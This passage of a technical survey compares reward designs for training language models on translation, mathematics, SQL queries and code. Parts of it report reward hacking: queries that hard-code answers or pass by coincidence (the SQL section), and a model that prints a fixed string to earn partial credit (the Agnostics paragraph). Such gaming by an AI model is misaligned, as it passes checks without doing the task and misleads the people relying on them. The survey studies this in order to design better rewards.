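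Subtracting a constant baseline that brought the expected reward to zero stopped the system from learning, although in theory a baseline should help. Choshen and colleagues concluded that the gain probably came from reinforcing whatever the model sampled. They suggested off-policy training as a possible remedy, because a model that learns only from its own samples mostly sees what it already considers likely.

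### The reply: baselines and a change of domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran similar experiments from two starting points. They pretrained one model on German–English TED talks and another on the WMT15 data, which come from other kinds of text. They then trained both on the TED talks with BLEU as the reward, varying the sampling temperature. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and values below 1 make the samples less varied. The table gives BLEU scores from beam search with a beam size of five.

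| Further training on TED talks | Pretrained on TED talks | Pretrained on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same with a baseline and temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |
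| Supervised fine-tuning on references | – | 29.38 |

A constant reward produced almost no gain from either starting point. From the starting point of 20.35 BLEU, rewards based on BLEU added up to 4.5 points with a policy gradient and 6.7 with minimum risk training. Minimum risk training used five samples per sentence and the policy gradient used one, so the two methods differed in more than their objective.

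The baseline alone raised BLEU by almost two points in the new domain. BLEU is never negative, so training without a baseline makes even bad translations more probable.

These results also show that peakiness can increase without a gain in BLEU. In the new domain, the constant reward more than doubled the average probability of the top token, a larger rise than any BLEU reward produced, but translation did not improve. The two effects are harder to separate in the runs with BLEU rewards, where each reduction in temperature, from 1.2 to 1 and then to 0.8, increased both. BLEU rose from 21.58 to 22.62 and then to 23.82.

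The results most likely conflict because Choshen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same corpus they had used for pretraining, which left little to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also gained only about half a point when they stayed within one domain. This explains why BLEU rewards helped so little in the earlier study, but not why a constant reward added 0.41 points there and 0.01 in the later one.

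The evidence contradicts the broad claim that reward does not matter in translation. Low-ranked tokens can also rise, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. Still, every policy gradient variant showed the peakiness effect. Both sides agree that the starting model has to be reasonably good, which is why MIXER began with likelihood training. Where references existed, fine-tuning on them worked better than training with any reward.

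### Random rewards in language models

The same question arose again in 2025, when researchers were training large language models on mathematics with GRPO. A constant reward provides no learning signal in GRPO because it always equals the group-average baseline, so the closest equivalent of the 2019 test is a random reward.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards of decreasing quality. Before training, the model's accuracy was 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

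| An answer earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a boxed expression | 13.8 |

Much of the gain seems to have come from a behavior the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models had no such useful behavior, and random rewards either failed to improve their accuracy or lowered it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that a claimed gain in reasoning should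 at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

It is less clear why random rewards should strengthen one habit over another. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can push a token's importance ratio (its new probability divided by its old one). With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This could favour what the model already does, and they saw no reliable improvement without clipping.

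Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result on the same model. Random rewards often helped without clipping and could hurt with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. They attribute the gains to the model's strength instead, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. That accounts for steadier training but does not explain why accuracy should rise, since random rewards on average favour neither right nor wrong answers.

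Memorisation is another possible explanation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated calculations that the model could not have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards caused performance to collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo.

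However, memorised test problems cannot fully explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated arithmetic problems and trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. The version from the end of pretraining scored 2.5% at the start. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After a little more training on higher-quality data, the starting score was 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

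The average gain of 26.8 points owed a lot to luck, since most of it came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. A single successful run with a weak reward is therefore poor evidence that the reward caused the improvement.

Mao and colleagues also separated the source of the samples from the model that learned from them. They stored answers from the version at the end of pretraining and from the slightly later one, gave them random rewards, and trained both versions on each of the two resulting datasets, with 16 runs per combination.

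| Source of the samples | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Better samples helped both versions of the model, but the later version gained more from either set of samples. Since the samples and rewards were the same for both versions, the difference must come from what each had learned before.

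### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If random rewards can make a model's existing behavior more frequent, correct rewards might be doing the same thing more efficiently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained model should keep its advantage over the base model at large k if training teaches it to solve new problems, but the base model should catch up if training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

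One study compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B before and after reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. It measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Tests on code and visual mathematics showed the same pattern.

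Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Reduced variety explains part of the lost coverage, but raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap.

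Supervised training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k. These off-policy samples could contain methods new to the smaller model.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B failed all 128 attempts on 12.4% of tasks, while the released post-trained version failed all 128 on 44.0%. The share of tasks solved in every attempt rose from 0% to 26.0%.

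The "sharpening tax" measure was positive in 36 of 42 cases across 14 pairs of models and three benchmarks. It compares how much each model gains from extra attempts, so it can be positive even if a model can still solve every problem it could before. For example, a model that reached its full pass@128 on the first attempt would gain nothing from more attempts. The companies' training recipes are also not fully public and may include supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the change.

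Results from smaller tests need more caution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its answer "decisive" after pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

Some work argues that training with rewards can give a model new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training stays within the base model's range because a problem with no correct sample gives it nothing to reinforce. On this view, the limit comes from the samples, and some outside structure can help the model get past it. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites other work arguing that prolonged training expands what models can solve and that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* provides some direct evidence. Correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B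 past its best-of-16 score on the new calculations, though 16 attempts is a weaker test than 256.

Loss of coverage also depends on the training method. Oh and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on hard problems and lowered it on easy ones. Compared with a fixed temperature, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks solved over repeated attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training on pass@k itself, and MaxRL, also from 2026, is a related method. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 16, the slope is about 14 when p is 0.01 and 0.0005 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

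Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a score of zero at pass@256 does not show that the model lacked the ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives almost every output some probability. They propose asking whether a model could produce a behaviour within a realistic number of attempts.

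By that standard, reweighting existing outputs can change a great deal. Many methods include a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a reference model. Li and Liu show that the ideal result multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β), up to a common factor, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0 and β is 0.1, this raises a success rate of 0.1% to 96%, but a rate of one in a billion to only about one in 45,000.

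All of the pass@k comparisons above use open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at leading laboratories.

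## Database queries rewarded by their result

BLEU and CIDEr score a text by its overlap with references. A database query can be tested more directly, by running it and checking whether it returns the right answer. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used this test as a reward for a network that translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its dataset, WikiSQL, has 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables, each question with a reference query. The network receives the question and the table's column names, but not the table's contents. The training and test data share no tables, so the network must handle unfamiliar columns.

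### Two queries with the same result

For the question "which males are older than 18", the reference query might end in

WHERE age > 18 AND gender = "male"

while the network writes

WHERE gender = "male" AND age > 18

Both queries return the same rows, but likelihood training penalises the one that differs from the reference, just as it lowered the probability of the good alternative in the three-output example.

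Suppose a query has two conditions that can go in either order, and a network starts with each one half of the time and always finishes the query correctly. Its expected reward is already at its maximum, but its likelihood loss is log 2, or about 0.69, because it gives the reference query a probability of only 0.5. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so a network that is always correct could have a loss of about 3.2 even though its expected reward is also at its maximum.

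### Seq2SQL's reward and results

Seq2SQL has three parts. One chooses an operation such as COUNT, another chooses the column to return, and the last writes the WHERE conditions token by token. Only the conditions have an order that doesn't matter, so Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for them. A query's reward is

- −2 if it is not valid SQL
- −1 if it is valid but returns the wrong result
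- +1 if it returns the right result

The total loss adds the likelihood losses for the operation and the column and subtracts the expected reward of the conditions. The policy gradient uses one sampled set of conditions per question and no separate baseline, although the negative rewards partly serve as one. As with MIXER, training began with likelihood alone, for all three parts. Before reinforcement learning, the network got 57.1% of test questions right and produced invalid SQL about 4.8% of the time, so its best guesses would have earned an average reward of about 0.09.

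| System | Identical to the reference | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier general-purpose parser | 23.4% | 35.9% |
| Network limited to words from the question, column names and SQL | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Seq2SQL, likelihood only | 47.4% | 57.1% |
| Seq2SQL with reinforcement learning | 48.3% | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 35.9% to 59.4%. The reward accounts for only 2.3 of those 23.5 points. Limiting the vocabulary added 17.4, and dividing the query into three parts added 3.8.

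Rewarding either order of the conditions cannot explain even the 2.3 points, because execution accuracy counts a reordered query as correct for every system in the table. A network that splits its probability between two correct orders is scored as correct whichever one it writes. The reward must therefore have changed some of the conditions themselves. For a question about a race in which A. J. Foyt had the pole position, the likelihood-trained network added a condition that the track was "a.j. foyt", and the network trained with rewards did not.

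### Predicting the conditions as a set

Xu, Liu and Song (2017) argued in *SQLNet* that a network doesn't need a reward to ignore the order of conditions if it never has to predict an order. SQLNet estimates the probability that each column appears in the WHERE clause, predicts how many columns are needed, and takes that many of the most probable ones. It then predicts an operator (=, > or <) and a value for each. Likelihood training works well here because the target is a set of columns, which doesn't depend on the order in which the reference lists them.

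SQLNet, trained without reinforcement learning, returned the correct result for 68.0% of test questions. Xu and colleagues reimplemented Seq2SQL because the original code was not available, and their version scored 60.4%.

Little of Seq2SQL's error came from the order of its WHERE conditions. When Xu and colleagues ignored order in grading, the accuracy of its WHERE clauses rose only from 60.2% to 61.2%. Predicting a set instead of a sequence raised it to 67.1%. Letting the network focus on different words of the question for each column added 2.9 points, and adjusting the word representations during training added 1.9.

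An arbitrary order could still have made training harder, which would explain part of the gain from 61.2% to 67.1%. The set-based design also removes a source of exposure bias. SQLNet predicts each condition without seeing the others, so a mistake in one cannot lead to a mistake in the next. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Equivalences that only execution reveals

Swapping two conditions never changes a query's result, so a suitable output format can remove the ambiguity. Other pairs of programs give the same output on some inputs and different outputs on others. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) studied such programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid and placing markers. The network received five pairs of grids, each showing the state before and after a run,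 and had to write one program that produced all five changes.

In one example, the robot has to leave four markers in a square. One program repeats the steps "put down a marker, move, turn left" four times. Another repeats them for as long as the robot's cell is empty, so it stops when the robot gets back to its first marker. Both programs solve the example, but if the second cell already held a marker, the second program would stop after one round. Since the programs are different, no output format could represent them as the same program. Only running them shows whether they agree on the grids in question.

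Bunel and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if it worked on the five input-output pairs the network was given and on a sixth it had not seen, and 0 otherwise. They trained on a million programs and started every reinforcement learning run from a network trained by maximum likelihood, because they could not get good results when training from scratch.

| Training | Top program correct | Top program identical to the reference | Correct program among the top 50 |
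|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 71.91% | 39.94% | 86.37% |
| REINFORCE | 68.39% | 34.74% | – |
| Expected reward over a beam | 75.72% | 8.21% | 83.49% |
| The same, rewarding the best of several programs | 76.20% | 31.25% | 85.86% |
| The same, also rewarding short running times | 77.12% | 32.17% | 85.38% |

Plain REINFORCE made the network worse. Bunel and colleagues point out that a pretrained network tends to sample the same few programs repeatedly. Their alternative is close to minimum risk training and shares its bias, but it takes its programs from beam search instead of random sampling, so they are all different and highly probable. It uses the same reward as REINFORCE, so the 7.3-point difference between the two comes from how they choose and weight programs.

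With the beam, accuracy rose, but the share of programs that matched the reference fell to 8.21%. Many of the network's top programs differed only by steps that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. A reward for correctness doesn't penalise these steps, whereas a likelihood loss would. Rewarding the best of several programs, which is much like training on pass@k, restored most of the matches.

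Every method that used a beam beat likelihood training on the first program, but none beat it on the top 50, as the last column of the table shows. The later dispute about pass@k in mathematics concerns a similar pattern.

Knowledge of the language's syntax helped less. A hand-written checker that blocked invalid tokens raised the accuracy of likelihood training from 71.91% to 72.07%, while a larger network without a checker reached 73.67%. A syntax checker removes invalid programs but doesn't show which valid ones do the same thing. With only 10,000 training programs, likelihood training reached 12.58%, a learned syntax checker raised this to 17.02%, and the beam-based reward raised it to 25.28%, while the accuracy of REINFORCE fell to zero.

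### The total probability of the correct outputs

Some training data gives the correct result for each question but no reference program. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) compares reinforcement learning with an older statistical method, maximum marginal likelihood, for training on such data. Maximum marginal likelihood treats the program as a hidden step between the question and the result, and maximises the probability of the correct result.

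With a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, expected reward is p, the chance that one sample is correct. That is also the total probability of all correct programs, so the two methods have the same objective for any single question:

p = Σ π(y | x), over all correct y

Ordinary likelihood training raises the probability of only one of these programs, the reference.

The methods differ once there are several questions. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the p's, whereas marginal likelihood maximises their product, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The gradients for one question are

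∇p = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x), over all correct y

∇log p = Σ [π(y | x) / p] ∇log π(y | x), over all correct y

The gradient of log p, where p is the pass rate, differs from the gradient of the expected reward only in being divided by p, which gives hard questions more weight. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 adds as much expected reward as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02, but the first change raises log p by 0.011 and the second by 0.69. MaxRL later applied the idea of optimising log p to mathematics problems.

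Guu and colleagues tested both weightings on instructions for manipulating small scenes, such as moving people or mixing chemicals. Each test had five instructions in a row, and training started from random parameters. With the same program search, marginal likelihood solved 34% to 48% of the tests across the three domains, while the reinforcement learning weights solved less than 1%. Reinforcement learning did much better with a separately tuned REINFORCE that added randomness to its sampling. It solved 34% to 45%, about the same as marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search.

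### Right results from wrong programs

A program can also reach the right result for the wrong reason. Suppose the instruction is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The right program identifies the man by his hat and the destination by the woman's shirt. But if the man also wears a red shirt and position 1 is next to the woman, a program that moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1 produces the same scene. Guu and colleagues call such programs spurious. They found on average at least 1,600 programs per training example that reached the right scene, and almost all of them were spurious.

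Neither objective distinguishes a spurious program from a correct one, since both depend only on the total probability of the right result. Training also tends to favour whichever program the model finds first. A spurious program with 100 times the probability of the correct one receives about 99% of their combined gradient weight, so its lead can persist. Short programs often have this advantage because an untrained model needs fewer lucky choices to produce them.

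On one training example, a model trained by marginal likelihood with beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program, which moved the second person in the list to position 2. RANDOMER, Guu and colleagues' method, gave the right result a lower total probability but spread it over many programs, including correct ones. The first model scored better on the objective that marginal likelihood maximises. But on new scenes it referred to people only by their position and never by their clothes.

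RANDOMER adds random choices to the beam search, so that it also explores programs to which the model assigns low probability, and it can give all successful programs more equal weight. More equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the domain with the most complex programs but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another. The variety of examples ultimately separates correct programs from spurious ones, which reach the right result by accident. A program that finds people by their yellow hats works wherever the instruction mentions a yellow hat, while spurious programs differ from scene to scene, so their gradients may partly cancel.

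### Execution rewards and supervised training since 2025

Current systems start from language models that already know SQL, and researchers usually test them on BIRD, a benchmark of large, untidy databases. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) compares BIRD scores of 62.0% for supervised training and up to 73.5% for methods that use execution rewards. These scores come from different systems, so the gap is weak evidence for the effect of the reward itself.

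Two studies each compared the methods on a single model, using GRPO for reinforcement learning. *CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and let the model run trial queries before answering.

| Training | Qwen, one query | Qwen, best of 6 | Gemma, one query | Gemma, best of 16 |
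|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Supervised | 57.0% | 69.0% | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | about 58% | – | 74.3% | 81.9% |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 2.9 points on Qwen and by 1.0 point on Gemma. The Gemma gap is only about 15 of the 1,534 test questions, and it is uncertain because Kakkar and colleagues report the untrained Gemma's score as 71.2% in one place and 71.7% in another, a difference half the size of the gap.

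The supervised models also learned from execution results. Gajjar and colleagues sampled six queries per training question from Qwen itself, ran them, and fine-tuned it on the 36,356 that returned the right result. They therefore compared imitating a fixed set of successful queries with training on continually drawn new samples, where advantages can also make failed queries less likely. They did not test whether execution results are a better training signal than reference queries.

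The source of the supervised data mattered more than the choice of method. When Gajjar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on about 5,000 correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 52% to about 46%. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the larger model's reasoning style, although this dataset was also much smaller than the one made from Qwen's own answers.

Kakkar and colleagues used outside information more selectively. They fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct answers where it had any. For questions it failed in all 16 attempts, they showed a model the reference query, asked it to write reasoning that led to that query, and kept the result if the final query ran correctly. This raised the best-of-16 score by 4.4 points, compared with 0.3 for reinforcement learning alone. The model trained with both methods kept the wider coverage and had the best single-query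 accuracy, which fits the view that policy gradients mainly make existing solutions more reliable.

Kakkar and colleagues also rewarded queries for more than their execution results. A correct result earned 2.0 of a possible 3.8 points, and a query could earn up to 1.0 more for using the same tables and columns as the reference. They added the extra terms because samples for one question often all succeed or all fail, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. Even so, typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups of samples in each step contained both correct and incorrect results.

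### Wrong queries that earn full reward

Spurious programs remain a problem in SQL. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes a model that had to count the customers who bought a grocery product in 2025 but counted orders instead. Every buyer in the database had placed exactly one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. In an altered copy of the database, the query returned 15 instead of the correct 12.

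Rai and colleagues therefore also ran each query on hidden copies of the database and gave the full reward only if its result matched the reference on all of them. In a test on prepared queries, this reduced the share of buggy queries that received full reward from 29.5% to 16.8%. For deliberate tricks, such as hard-coding the answer in the query, the share fell from 54.1% to 1.9%. The stricter check rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. Using a larger database also exposed many accidental matches, but it did not expose hard-coded answers.

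The stricter reward's better detection did not improve training. Rai and colleagues trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters on a version of this reward that gives partial credit for each matching copy. Over three runs, the model answered 8.4% of new questions correctly, compared with 11.7% when trained on the ordinary reward. The difference ranged from −7.2 to +1.2 points across runs, so the ordinary reward was not clearly better either. The two rewards had disagreed on only 5% to 7% of the samples, which left little room for the stricter one to help.

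Rewarding only a query's result also ignores information in the reference query. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a query that counts female students correctly but joins the student table to two tables it doesn't need. The query is slower and more likely to break if the database changes, yet it earns the same reward as the reference. A query that filters for "Female" where the database has "F" earns no reward, even if everything else is right. In a simulation of GRPO, unnecessary tables that never affected the result were still in 20% of queries after 2,000 steps, while the rate of wrong filters fell from 30% to 0.4%. Likelihood training on concise references would discourage the extra tables, because the references don't include them.

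A wrong reference query harms both likelihood training, which teaches the model to imitate the query, and training with an execution reward, which rewards the model for reproducing the query's result. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had experts check 2,500 training examples from BIRD. The experts corrected 61% of them, and the reference query itself was wrong in 52%.

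Qwen3-235B was 11 to 16 points more accurate after reinforcement learning on the corrected examples than after the same training on the original data. Zhu and colleagues also measured a false positive rate of 32.8% for rewards based on results alone, so they added a check that the generated query is logically equivalent to the reference query, and a reward for using the background knowledge supplied with the question. With these changes, Kimi-K2.6 reached 93.0% on a corrected version of BIRD when it took the most common result of 16 attempts. Human experts had scored 92.96% on BIRD's own test set. These comparisons vary the data and the reward but not the training method, so they don't show how well supervised training on the same corrected queries would have worked.

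## Programs rewarded by running them

A database query returns one result, which a grader can compare with the correct one. A general program has to work on many inputs, so programmers check it with unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. Researchers then have to combine the test results into a single reward. A program can fail by not compiling, by crashing, or by passing only nine tests out of ten, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether these failures should earn different rewards.

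### CodeRL's four grades

*CodeRL* (2022) describes an early system that trained a language model on test results. The model, CodeT5, had 770 million parameters. It learned from APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from programming websites with about 21 tests each, half of which served as the test set. A program's reward is

- −1 if it does not compile
- −0.6 if it crashes
- −0.3 if it runs but fails at least one test
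- +1 if it passes every test

CodeRL uses four reward grades, one more than Seq2SQL. As in self-critical training for captions, it subtracts the reward of the model's greedy output from the reward of each sampled program. If the greedy program crashes, a sampled program that runs but fails a test has an advantage of −0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.3, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. The model can therefore learn from these grades before it has solved any problem.

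CodeRL also trains a second network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. It multiplies each token's gradient by the probability that the critic assigns, at that token, to the program's actual outcome. This is meant to avoid penalizing every token equally for one misplaced character.

The first stage was up to ten epochs of likelihood training on reference programs. The table shows how several kinds of further training changed the share of test problems solved.

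| Further training | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| Likelihood on references | 1.50% | 2.26% |
| Likelihood on references and on the model's own samples, right or wrong | 1.76% | 2.66% |
| Policy gradient alone | 1.64% | 2.56% |
| Likelihood and policy gradient together | 2.20% | 3.10% |

More likelihood training made the model worse, apparently through overfitting. Adding the model's own samples as if they were all correct recovered part of the loss, so 0.26 of the 0.70 points between the second row and the last required no information from the tests. The full method gained 0.2 points over stopping that training early, which is ten of the 5,000 test problems. It scored 1.62% without the critic and 1.36% without the greedy baseline. The paper's headline score of 2.69% also depends on a generation procedure that runs each problem's example tests and repairs failed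 programs.

### Penalising the faulty line

When a Python program crashes, the error message usually gives a line number. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) penalises only the tokens on that line, scaling the penalty up so that a short line counts as much as a whole program. Timeouts and runaway recursion have no single faulty line, so RLTF penalises the whole program for them. It applies no line penalty for indentation errors, because the message often fails to locate their cause. A further reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed) gives partial credit.

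Liu and colleagues also changed where the samples came from. CodeRL had collected its samples in advance, whereas RLTF kept a buffer of the 6,400 newest programs and refreshed it every 50 updates. They tested the two changes separately on the same CodeT5 model.

| pass@1 on APPS | Samples collected in advance | Recent samples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRL's grades | 1.29% | 1.37% |
| All of RLTF's rewards | 1.34% | 1.45% |

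Supervised training alone scored 1.30%, so CodeRL's grades did not improve pass@1 when the samples were old. The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by only about eight problems, so these small differences are uncertain. The full method had a clearer effect over many attempts, raising pass@1000 from 17.80% with supervised training to 19.92%. On a second model, RLTF reduced the share of programs that crashed but increased the share that ran and gave wrong answers, which suggests that crashes are easier to reduce through training than faulty logic.

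Tests can score a program no matter who wrote it. In *B-Coder*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to learn from programs written by people or generated earlier by a model, without the bias these cause in a policy gradient. Their network learns to predict the final reward that would follow from each possible next token, and can learn this from programs of any origin. A standard version got steadily worse, even on its training problems, until they initialised the predictions from a pretrained language model and made the updates more conservative.

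### When partial credit misleads

Most later work gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. As with database queries, GRPO then learns nothing from a group of samples that all fail or all pass.

Partial credit, usually the share of tests passed, often makes the rewards in such a group differ, but it can reward the wrong approach. Suppose a problem has ten tests. Eight use small inputs, and two use inputs so large that only an efficient algorithm finishes in time. The model can write a slow brute-force program, which always passes the eight small tests. Or it can attempt the efficient algorithm, in which case its program passes all ten tests 30% of the time and otherwise has a bug and passes only two.

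| Reward | Brute force | Attempt at a full solution |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0.30 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Square of the share | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Square root of the share | 0.89 | 0.61 |

With partial credit, the model maximises its expected reward by never attempting the efficient algorithm. Attempts would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to earn more reward than brute force, and training makes them rarer before the model can reach that success rate.

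*RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so the last tests add more to the reward than the first. In the example above, squaring narrows the gap, but brute force still earns the higher reward. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, instead wanted the first passed test to count for more than all the others together, which requires raising the share to a power below 1.

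The most careful comparison showed no lasting benefit from partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with 16 samples per problem and used each batch for a single update, so training stayed on-policy. RLOO in the table is REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other samples as the baseline.

| Model and method | pass@1, all or nothing | pass@1, partial credit | pass@16, all or nothing | pass@16, partial credit |
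|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO on the first model, partial credit sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards a third of the way through training gave about the same final performance as using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

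To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems for which a group contained no correct program. They had a language model sort the failures into programs that needed a small repair and programs that took the wrong approach. Both kinds were present for 318 problems, and for 116 of those the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. The updates from different samples therefore tended to oppose each other, and together they barely changed the probability of a correct solution. With either reward, though, the first model in the table solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model that solves almost none.

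*Beyond Binary* (2026) also found that plain partial credit did worse than rewarding only the outcome, even when harder tests counted for more. It reports better results from partial credit after a further calibration of the weights.

Rewarding a program just for running is riskier still. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a less common programming language. A program earned 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for running without an error but giving a wrong answer. The model began to announce a "draft" and then print a fixed string such as "0", which reliably earns 0.2. A real attempt with a 10% chance of passing, a 40% chance of giving a wrong answer and a 50% chance of crashing would average only 0.18. The models trained with the partial reward solved fewer problems than one trained without it.

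### Agents that repair real software

Since 2025, much of this research has moved from short puzzles to real software projects. A task consists of a bug report, a copy of the project from before the fix, and hidden tests that fail on this copy. Working as an agent, the model runs commands, reads the output, edits files and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The tests then produce one reward for a run that may have taken more than a hundred steps.

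In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on 7,249 such tasks. They first sampled ten runs per task from the model itself and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 runs that passed. Then they applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO, again with ten runs per task. The reward was 1 if the patch passed the tests, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. *SWE-Master* (2026) started with successful runs from two stronger models, then used a version of GRPO with four runs per task and a reward of 1 for passing all tests. The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bugs in Python projects.

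| Model | Source of the supervised runs | Supervised | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Golubev and colleagues) | The model itself | 20.5% | 39.0% |
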